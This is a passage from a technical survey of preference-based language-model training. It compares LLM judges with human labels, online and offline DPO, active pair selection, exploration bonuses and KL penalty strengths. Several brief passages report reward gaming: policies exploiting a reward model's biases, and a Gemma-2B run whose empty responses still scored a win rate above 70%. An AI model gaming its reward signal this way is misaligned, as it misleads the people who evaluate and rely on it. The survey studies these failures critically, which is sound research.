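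s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about s·√(2·log 2M) above average. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3, so moving further than a KL of about 13 can't raise this ceiling. Raising the ceiling by 41% requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

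The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, the proof assumes the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. An online learner uses earlier labels to decide which responses to compare next, so the data limit doesn't apply to it directly.

All these experiments use a large model's judgments as the ground truth. They measure how much a small model's errors can distort a policy, but not how the large model's judgments differ from people's.

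### How closely judges agree with people

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared 50 open-weight judges with human labels on eight benchmarks. The table gives average agreement on four of those benchmarks. The last column is for a *probe*, a small classifier that is trained on human labels and reads a judge's internal activations instead of its verdict.

| Benchmark | Single verdict | Average of both orders | Probe |
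|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |

The averages include some very small models, so a developer could choose a better judge than these figures suggest. On MT-Bench, two people agree only 64.6% of the time, which limits how often any judge can match a person's label. If a fraction p of people prefer the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.646 at p = 0.77. Even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match one person's label at most about 77% of the time.

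The adversarial part of LLMBar pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better on the surface, and the judges do worse than chance on it. Always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, so the probe could partly be detecting length. The probe still scored 68.6% with the influence of length and eight other surface features removed. The judges' activations therefore contain information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect.

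Many of AI judges' verdicts depend on which answer comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the result for 24% of pairs with the most stable judge and 53% with the least stable. The direction of the bias also varies. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favored the first answer on average in every language tested, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second in *BayesJudge* (2026).

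Position bias does limited damage if the order of the responses is random. Suppose a judge decides by position alone in 24% of pairs and otherwise chooses as people would. A response that people prefer 73% of the time then wins 68% of its duels, and the learner estimates its lead in reward as 0.73 instead of 1. If position decides 53% of pairs, the estimate falls to 0.44. Shrinking all rewards resembles lowering η, and the learner needs more labels to detect the smaller differences. But if the current policy's answer always came first and the reference policy's second, a bias toward the first position would inflate the estimated reward of whatever the current policy writes more often than the reference policy does.

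Reward models avoid the problem by scoring each answer separately. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), requiring judges to give the same verdict with the answers in either order lowered the accuracy of general-purpose judges by 8% to 24%, but made no difference to reward models. Reward models were still less accurate overall than the other judges.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove length bias. When people called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is an advantage of about 0.79, most of the usual reward range from 0 to 1. The bias varies between models. GPT-4o-mini favored long answers more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B favored them slightly less than people did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in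 three of four judges and warns that overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

No reward function can represent cyclic preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such preferences with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and more of them with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Cycles were generally more common when the compared models were close in quality. Online training produces many close pairs, since both responses often come from the same policy. A learner with a general preference model would then converge to the equilibrium of the game defined by the judge's preferences, including the cyclic ones.

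### Fresh AI labels against older human labels

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in its family, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge and η = 10 for DPO. For the offline baseline, they ran DPO on human labels collected beforehand. On a summarization task, human raters preferred the online model in 64% of comparisons and the offline one in 8%; the rest were ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 59% and 20%.

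The result depended heavily on the judge. This table shows how often online DPO won on summarization, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

| Judge during training | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF with a fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

Training on fresh samples labeled by a weak judge worked less well than training on older human labels, so generating data online isn't enough by itself. Human raters saw less difference, giving the model trained with the smallest judge 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

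In another test, the researchers ran online DPO with the fixed reward model from their AI-feedback baseline as the labeler. The resulting model won less than 30% of comparisons against the model trained on labels directly from PaLM 2-L.

This study can't show whether AI labels are as good as human ones, because the human labels were also older and were often for other models' responses. A fair test would have people label the same fresh pairs, which would be expensive because the model's behavior took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 comparisons, to change visibly.

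That cost is the main argument for judges, and the theory supports it up to a point. With constants set to one, a linear reward with d features fitted to n human labels has a mean squared error of about d/n. Matching a judge with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 therefore takes about 100d labels, which is 1,000 for ten features and about 410,000 for the 4,096 features of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A developer who can afford far fewer human labels may do better with the judge, provided its error stays at 0.1 on the responses that training produces.

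### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Simply mixing human and judge labels helps only a little. If 20% of labels come from people and the judge's errors are small, the fitted reward keeps about 80% of each error. The bound on the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.064, and collecting more labels in the same proportion doesn't lower it further.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the human labels to estimate the judge's bias. The judge also labels the pairs that people have labeled, and the method computes the DPO loss on these pairs with each set of labels. The loss with the judge's labels minus the loss with the human labels measures how much the judge distorts training. The method subtracts this difference from the loss on the judge's much larger dataset, after reweighting if the two sets of responses come from different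 models.

Under their stronger assumptions, and with the weights known, the remaining shortfall in reward is proportional to

√(v/N) + √(v·ν/n),

where N is the number of judge labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the policy class and ν the rate at which judge and human labels disagree. Human labels alone would give √(v/n), so with enough judge labels, the correction needs only a fraction ν as many from people. A judge that disagrees 30% of the time thus saves 70% of the human labels. The savings have a limit, because ν includes disagreement among people. On MT-Bench, even a perfect judge would disagree with at least 23% of individual labels, so it could reduce the number needed by a factor of about four at most.

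In the summarization test, 20% of the labels came from the trusted source and the rest from a judge adjusted to favor long summaries. The correction raised the win rate from 71.8% with plain mixing to 74.6%, while training only on trusted labels gave 81.6%. With 5% trusted labels, the correction raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. An online version improved by about four points according to Claude Haiku 5.5, which also stood in for people in these tests, but not according to another evaluator.

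Du and colleagues model the judge's bias explicitly. If z is the difference in features between two responses, people prefer the first with probability σ(⟨θ,z⟩) and the judge with probability σ(⟨θ,z⟩ + ⟨b,w⟩). The vector w describes what might sway the judge, such as position or extra length, and the learner estimates θ and b together. The learner can detect a position bias from judge labels alone, because position isn't part of the human reward, but it needs human labels to separate people's preference for length from the judge's additional preference for it. Those human labels have to determine only one weight. With ten independent, equally informative features and one biased direction, that takes about a tenth as many human labels as learning all ten weights from people.

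If w captures all of the judge's bias and human labels remain a fixed share of the total, the shortfall again shrinks at a rate of 1/n. If w omits a source of that bias, more data won't remove the resulting error.

Calibrating the judge in advance is less reliable because an online learner changes which pairs it sees. For example, a judge might overrate long answers in conversation and underrate them in coding. These errors could cancel out in a balanced test set but reappear if the learner mostly requests labels for conversations. Du and colleagues therefore choose pairs that reveal the most about human preferences after allowing for the judge's bias. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with a selection rule that ignored the bias.

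Developers can also choose, for each pair, whether a person or a model labels it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, HyPER, which improves the mix of labels for training reward models. Its experiments covered reward models and best-of-n selection, but not training a policy on the mixed labels.

An imperfect reward model can also help without supplying any labels. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm in which people label every comparison, but some of the responses come from the Gibbs policies of existing reward models. This works because a policy with a high regularized value must also cover the optimal policy well. At η = 1, with rewards between 0 and 1, a policy whose regularized value is 0.1 below the optimum has an average coverage ratio of at most 1.93. This bound relies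 on a strong KL penalty, since at η = 10 the same shortfall allows a ratio of nearly 500 million. If one of the reward models is good, the learner loses little in the early rounds. Its regret, measured against people's preferences, later grows like √T, so the reward models' errors don't leave a permanent gap.

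## Does active exploration help real language models?

Every label costs money, whether it comes from a person or a large judge model, so developers want to learn as much as possible from each one. In the theory, exploration serves this purpose, but experimenters use the word for three different changes. The first replaces a fixed dataset with fresh responses from the current policy. The second selects which of those responses to compare instead of pairing them at random. The third adds a bonus that changes which responses the policy generates. A team that makes all three changes at once can get a large gain without learning which change produced it.

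### Fresh responses against a fixed dataset

The most careful test of the first change is in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Both learners started with the same labels, which came from relabeling four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model instead of people. The offline learner trained directly on those labels with the IPO loss. The online learner first fitted a smaller preference model to them, then used that model to label pairs from its current policy. It therefore used more compute but no extra golden labels.

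Tang and colleagues compared online and offline learners at equal KL from the starting model, because a policy can look better just by moving further from that model. At a given KL, the online policy generally had the higher win rate on all four tasks, and its peak win rate was also higher. The gap was widest for summarization and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favored the offline learner, whose learning rate, penalty and training length were tuned, while the online learner used one setting throughout. But the evidence is limited because the golden model also judged the results and the policies had only 770 million parameters.

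The theory's first explanation for a gap between online and offline training is coverage. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run (about 128,000, at 32 per step for 4,000 steps), shuffled them and trained an offline learner on the result, which gave it exactly the same coverage as the online learner. It did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four tasks and came close to the online policy only on Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

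The theory has trouble explaining this result because it usually assumes that the learner minimizes its loss exactly. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so its minimum doesn't depend on their order. The difference must come from gradient descent, which seems to work best on responses that the policy would currently write. Another test fits this explanation. An offline learner was trained from the original starting point on pairs written by the finished online policy, and it still had a low win rate even though those responses were much better.

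In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta found a larger gap between offline and online training on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 user prompts, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler, and in separate runs on mathematics problems with an automatic answer checker. The offline learner used responses from the initial model throughout. Every ten steps, the semi-online learner refreshed the model that writes the responses, while the online learner refreshed it at every step. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group.

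| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard score | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| Online GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

GPT-4 models judged the first two benchmarks, so the evaluator was not the labeler. Responses got longer during online training on user prompts because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues countered this by choosing checkpoints on length-normalized reward. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, so length is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. The reported errors are at most about 1.6 points for AlpacaEval and MATH-500, but they reflect variation in the evaluation, not between repeated training runs. However, online training on user prompts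 lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

The semi-online results are encouraging for the batched algorithms in the theory. On mathematics, even refreshing only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as full online training. With user prompts, however, training became unstable when refreshes were that infrequent.

Fresh data doesn't always win, however. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either the existing responses in the UltraFeedback dataset or fresh ones from the model itself. The same small preference model, PairRM, labeled both sets. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates after one round:

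| Model | Before | Existing responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After a first round on existing responses, a second round on fresh ones raised Zephyr's win rate to 33.3%, while a second round on existing ones brought it to only 23.8%. The changes for Phi-2 are small enough to be noise.

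Sun and colleagues argue that a model first needs diverse data and later needs high-quality data that it generates itself. A simpler explanation is coverage. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of different models, some much better than an untrained Zephyr. If a weak model rarely writes a good answer, most of the new pairs it generates compare two poor ones. Kim and colleagues' proof that coverage improves also requires batches large enough for the starting coverage.

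*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, also found an advantage for offline DPO. With the same reward model labeling both, offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. *CroCo* suggests that a policy trained against live scores from an external reward model learns to exploit that model's biases. This can happen, but it can't always, because the online learners of Tang and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on labels from separate models and did better than their offline counterparts.

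### Choosing which pairs to label

If a policy generates sixteen responses to a prompt, there are 120 possible pairs, and the labeler may see only one. *Active selection* means choosing that pair based on some measure of how useful its label will be.

*Thompson sampling* is a long-standing rule for exploration. The learner draws one reward function at random from those that still fit the data, then picks the response that looks best under it. Double Thompson sampling does this twice, with independent draws, to get a pair. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applied this idea to reward models. According to Asghari and colleagues, it showed that uncertainty-guided exploration can significantly improve a reward model, but it kept the language model fixed. They report that active methods in the earlier literature reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on narrower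 sets of prompts than their own.

Their own experiment in 2026 is the most ambitious test so far. They attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model of their nine-billion-parameter Gemma policy, which added less than 5% to its parameters. Each network separately predicts which response will win a duel, and for every prompt the learner labels the pair on which these predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the policy's responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.". The networks' predictions differed little on that pair, so the learner instead chose a pair with the responses "positive" and "Neutral".

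With fewer than 20,000 labels, this learner matched an offline learner that had 200,000. But several changes contributed to that tenfold reduction in labels. It used fresh responses and updated both models after every batch. It also added a small constant, called an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. The nudge slightly raises the probability of both responses in a pair, and it stopped the collapse that Asghari and colleagues had seen in earlier online methods. The fair comparison for active selection is their online learner with random pairs, which lacked only the ensemble and its choice of pairs and still did much better than offline training. The paper plots the further gain from selection but doesn't give a numerical value for it.

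The headline claim of a thousandfold reduction in labels is an extrapolation. It compares a million online labels with a billion offline labels, 5,000 times as many as the offline learner received. The fitted curves also assume that both methods would eventually win every comparison. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the results, so some of the gain may come from learning that simulator's quirks faster.

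*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested online DPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with equal numbers of labels for active and random selection and three random seeds per setting. Each run had 625 steps of 64 pairs and used every pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels. The labelers ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

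Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, labeler and model, including all six with a GPT-5 model as the labeler. With GPT-5 as the labeler and Qwen2.5-7B as the trained model, the win rate against the starting model was 54.7% for random selection and 49.0% for active selection. In six of the ten combinations where active selection did better, the models trained on random pairs lost more than nine points of accuracy on standard benchmarks because some of the runs collapsed. Active selection sometimes prevented such a collapse, but it caused one in another setting. It also made each cycle of labeling and training about 20 times slower.

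The win rates need careful interpretation because the same model provided the preference labels and judged the responses. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering, and by step 500 its win rate was above 70% even though every sampled response was empty.

However, Oh and colleagues tested a different selection rule from the one in the theory. The theory looks for pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree, while their rule first picks prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then pairs whose estimated rewards differ most. A policy can write varied answers even when the learner knows how good each one is, and a large estimated difference often means that the learner can already predict the winner. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one popular heuristic, but only weak evidence against exploration by uncertainty. Oh and colleagues list testing only one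 selection rule as a limitation.

### Large gaps or uncertain pairs?

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did test selection rules from the dueling-bandit literature. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open models wrote a response, and the rule picked two of them for a large language model to judge. The uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble like the one Asghari and colleagues used. The team then used each finished dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages AlpacaEval 2 and three benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness.

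| Selection rule | Pair it chooses | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
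| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's response and a 0.6-billion one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax, Saha's rule from 2021, did clearly worse than random selection for DPO. It did slightly better for the reward model, though the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which favor response pairs with large gaps in quality, did much better than random selection for both DPO and the reward model. DPO produced a better model from 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by these methods than from 60,000 random ones.

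This seems to contradict the statistics. The logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows, so one label on a tied pair gives as much information as about five and a half labels on a pair where one response's reward is 3 points higher. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore selects near-ties to train a reward model, and gets better results per label than existing methods on real preference data.

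But the label on a near-tie is also close to a coin flip. A learner that sees many such pairs can average out the noise, whereas DPO with one pair per prompt makes whichever response won more likely and the other less likely. When the gap between the responses is large, that update is nearly always in the right direction. This would explain why pairing the best response with the worst, as Dong and colleagues did in their open recipe, works better than the information content of those pairs implies. The loss also matters. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection did remarkably well once the dataset was large.

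DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, uses no labels and always counts the large Qwen model as the winner, yet it had the highest DPO score of any rule. Much of the benefit in this experiment may therefore come from imitating strong models and avoiding the habits of weak ones, rather than from learning what the judge prefers. The same data was by far the worst for training a reward model.

An online learner can't get such large gaps so easily, because all its candidates come from one policy. That may be why choosing large estimated differences helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. It also fits the success of Asghari and colleagues, who trained a separate reward model on uncertain pairs to gain more information about the reward. To give the policy a clear signal, they then trained it on the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, among other pairs.

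*AERO* (2026) makes a similar division. When the expensive labeler will judge the pair, the algorithm picks one response by Thompson sampling and matches it with the opponent against which the outcome is most uncertain. When the reward model will supply the label, it picks the pair on which the reward model is most confident. It also drops pairs that seem to be genuine toss-ups. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) instead derives its choice of pairs from the final objective. It generates many responses from the reference policy and allocates a fixed number of labels to the pairs that best determine the reward directions the optimized policy depends on.

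### Bonuses against plain online training

The evidence for exploration bonuses is weaker. The improvements found with XPO, VPO and SELM don't by themselves establish that exploration was responsible, because a bonus also changes the policy in a way unrelated to uncertainty.

Averaged over n responses from the reference policy, XPO's bonus term α·Σ log π(a²|x) equals a constant minus α·n·KL(π_ref‖π). Minimizing this term therefore increases the forward KL, pushing the policy away from the reference even when there is nothing left to learn. This partly counteracts the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference.

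A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two responses have rewards that differ by 1, the reference policy produces each half the time, and η = 10. The learner has unlimited comparisons between its own policy and the reference. Without a bonus, it recovers the difference of 1 exactly. With α = 0.0087, setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives a fitted difference of 1.5, which leads to the same policy as learning without a bonus at η = 15. In the theory, α shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, so the distortion fades, but it persists if a developer keeps α fixed.

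A model trained with a bonus might thus score higher only because it has moved further from its starting point, which a smaller β would achieve more simply. Testing whether exploration itself helps would require comparing models at equal KL, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, or tuning β separately for the baseline.

Response length is a smaller concern. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, exploration bonuses made responses only about 4% longer, which could explain part of a small improvement but hardly a large one.

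The choice of baseline matters too, because these bonuses all modify DPO. Asghari and colleagues tried several methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model. The best of them improved on offline training but did much worse than their online learner with a reward model and random pairs. DPO with a bonus may therefore improve on DPO alone and still do worse than a method with a reward model and no bonus.

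An exploration bonus may fail because it leads to the wrong comparisons, as in the counterexamples from *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Its failure would therefore not prove that exploration is useless.

### Where a bonus should matter

According to the theory, a bonus should make little difference when the penalty is strong and the reference policy covers good responses, but a larger difference as the penalty weakens. None of these experiments compared training with and without a bonus at several penalty strengths, so this prediction remains untested on language models.

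KL penalties in practice are often weak by the theory's standards. Many DPO experiments use η = 10, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* cites best values of β around 0.01 and 0.02 (η = 100 and η = 50) for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In the two-response example where greedy sampling gets stuck, the first informative duel takes about 36 billion rounds to occur at η = 50.

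Plain online training doesn't take that long in practice, because for most prompts a modern model writes good responses far more often than the once in about 72 billion attempts assumed in the example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47.4% of MATH-500 before any further training. Oh and colleagues give a similar reason for their null result, which is that the policy's own responses are varied and relevant enough for random pairs to provide a strong signal.

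However, an average can hide the prompts that need exploration. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics, they skipped any problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because it gave no pair to learn from. This removed roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch of their mixed training runs. On a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, sixteen samples include a correct answer only 1.6% of the time. In the other 98.4% of cases, every candidate is wrong, so better selection can't help.

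A bonus could in principle help there, because it changes what the policy writes. Without one, online training seems to narrow what the policy writes. In the same mathematics runs, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied during training with both DPO and GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for variety, but found it hard to keep the variety stable. Such a reward treats all unusual tokens alike, whereas the bonuses in the theory are meant to favor responses that might be good.

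## Which assumptions language-model training meets

Besides good coverage, exact Gibbs policies and labels that reflect people's preferences, the guarantees require several simpler assumptions. For their 2026 theorems, Wang and colleagues assume that prompts arrive independently from one distribution, that the reference policy is fixed and gives every response some probability, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner's class contains the true reward. Many theorems also need a small eluder dimension. Language-model training meets some of these conditions only partly and others hardly at all.

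### Prompts from a fixed distribution

A developer who shuffles a fixed set of prompts comes close to meeting this assumption, but the guarantee then applies only to that set, not to the prompts users send later.

Developers also filter prompts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes training on synthetic tasks for general-purpose agents. The team kept only the 4,417 tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of passing this filter. The prompt distribution is still fixed if the filter runs once, before training, but the guarantee no longer applies to the prompts with the worst coverage. Lanchantin and colleagues filter every batch by the current policy's success, so their mix of prompts changes as the policy improves.

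A changing mix of prompts can weaken the greedy bound that doesn't use the eluder dimension, because its proof uses errors on past prompts to limit the error on the next one. If coding prompts rise from 5% of the mix to 50%, errors on coding count ten times as much, and the bound can grow tenfold. The argument for KL-UCB still works if we measure regret on the prompts that actually arrive, because the eluder dimension already accounts for the worst possible sequence of prompts.

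### One preference function, many annotators

The general preference model can hold even when annotators disagree. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair, P(a beats b) is the average of the annotators' individual probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model also requires that preferences have no cycles, and averaging can produce cycles even when each annotator's ranking is consistent.

But the pool of annotators has to stay the same. Suppose one group prefers the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and another group prefers it 20% of the time. With equal numbers from each group, the short answer wins half its duels and the fitted rewards are equal. If the first group supplies 70% of the next round's labels and neither group's preferences change, the short answer wins 62% of its duels, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.49. At η = 10, that advantage multiplies the policy's odds of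 giving the short answer over the long one by about 130.

Labels from one person aren't independent either. Suppose annotators' chances of preferring one response over another vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of ten annotators then typically differs from the population average by about 6 points, however many labels each provides, which is an error of 0.25 in the reward difference. With a thousand labels from a thousand people, the typical error would be only 1.6 points.

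When people want different things, even an exact estimate of their average preference may be a poor training target. The theory can account for these differences if the prompt includes information about the user, since the optimal policy can then differ between users. Tasks with an automatic checker don't have this problem, because the checker always applies the same rule.

### Rewards in a known range

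Automatic checkers also tend to give rewards in a known range, often 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Scores from a reward model have no natural limits, and some guarantees weaken exponentially as the range grows.

Training code can also change the scale of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes GRPO as subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Only the division changes the Gibbs policy. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 2 at p = 50% and to about 10 at p = 1% or 99%. With a KL weight of 0.1, η is 20 at p = 50% and about 100 at p = 1% or 99%, so no single η describes the whole run.

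*MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, uses this division without a KL penalty, so the division only changes how much each prompt counts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 subtract the average without dividing.

### Realizability

What happens if no function in the learner's class matches the true reward? Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch by

ζ = min over R of max over x and a of |R(x,a) − r(x,a)|,

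where R ranges over the learner's class and r is the true reward. Thus ζ is the largest error that the best available function makes on any response to any prompt.

Their algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to the bonus, so that the optimistic reward still exceeds the true one. With numerical ratings as feedback, its regret is at most of order

η·[d·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²].

The first term grows slowly, but the second grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average regret per round never falls below about ηζ². With η = 10, d = 10, ζ = 0.05 and a logarithm of 28, this floor is 0.025, and the two terms are equal after about 112,000 rounds. After that, most of the bound comes from the mismatch, which more data does not reduce. Lowering the floor to 0.001 requires a ζ of 0.01.

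This definition of ζ is strict, because one badly misjudged string of gibberish can make it large. But ignoring rare errors is risky when the penalty is weak. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to a worthless kind of response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts, and 0 to everything else. The Gibbs policy for these scores produces the worthless kind 2% of the time at η = 10 and almost always at η = 20.

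Developers can't measure ζ, because that would require knowing the true reward of every possible response. Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several candidate values, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and choosing among them with a standard selection method. They leave open what happens when the feedback is comparisons instead of ratings, when the error is small only on average over the policy's responses, and when errors are occasionally very large.

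### The eluder dimension of neural networks

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves that even a single ReLU neuron can have an exponentially large eluder dimension. The proof uses many unit vectors, no two of which point in nearly the same direction. For each vector, some neuron gives a positive output on it and zero on all the others. A learner that has tested a million of these vectors and always seen zero therefore still can't tell whether the next will also give zero.

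With 100 inputs, there are at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, such vectors on which the output can be 0.25. If λ = 1, each new vector adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the sum that defines the eluder dimension. The sum therefore grows in proportion to T for the first 10¹⁵ rounds, so a regret bound that contains it is useless throughout those rounds.

The flat part of the ReLU causes this. If the slope of a neuron's output always stays between 0.1 and 1, the eluder dimension is at most about 100 times that of a linear class. This bound covers a single neuron, not a network. Li, Foster and colleagues also show that a class can be far from linear and still have a small eluder dimension. Their example is the class of functions that test whether a chosen subset of d bits contains an odd number of ones. Its eluder dimension is at most d, but representing it with an increasing function of a linear score takes about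 2^(d/2) features.

The measure is too pessimistic, but only in part, according to Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer, finding the best action can take exponentially many trials, even without noise. An optimistic learner can also take exponentially long when the true reward is linear, because it keeps testing nonlinear possibilities. They therefore aim for a local maximum, an action that no small change improves.

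The KL penalty makes the problem easier because a response that is extremely hard to find adds little to the penalized objective. If the reference policy assigns probability 10⁻¹⁵ to the only good response, the optimal policy at η = 10 assigns it only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Missing that response lowers the regularized value by about 2 × 10⁻¹².

The greedy bound that avoids the eluder dimension still contains log N, which is also large for a neural network. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(128 billion) functions, so log N could be as high as 89 billion. If the features are frozen and only a final layer of 4,096 weights is trained, the maximum falls to about 45,000. Real reward models may behave as if they were far simpler than either figure implies, because training starts from a pretrained network and real text varies far less than arbitrary vectors do, but neither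 reason gives developers a number to use in the bound.

### KL weights converted to η

To compare published KL weights with the theory, we have to rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If rewards span a range B and the KL weight is β, the equivalent η is B/β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes the same conversion by dividing its KL weight by the size of the reward.

Several recent papers report their KL weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tests 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1 for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and uses 0.07 for the seven-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 13-billion one. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses 0.1. *Where to Look* (2026), which trains a model to move to a target viewpoint, compares 0.05 with 0.01. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, uses 0.04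 for its GRPO baseline on small tasks and 0.001 for language models on grade-school mathematics.

| Recipe | KL weight | η if rewards span 1 | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO experiments of Xiong, Dong, Guo and their colleagues | 0.1 | 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 13B and 7B | 0.1 and 0.07 | 10 and 14 | 4.9 × 10⁸ and 2.6 × 10¹² |
| *Where to Look* | 0.05 and 0.01 | 20 and 100 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ and 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
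| *Target Policy Optimization*, small tasks | 0.04 | 25 | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, language models | 0.001 | 1,000 | about 10⁸⁶⁹ |

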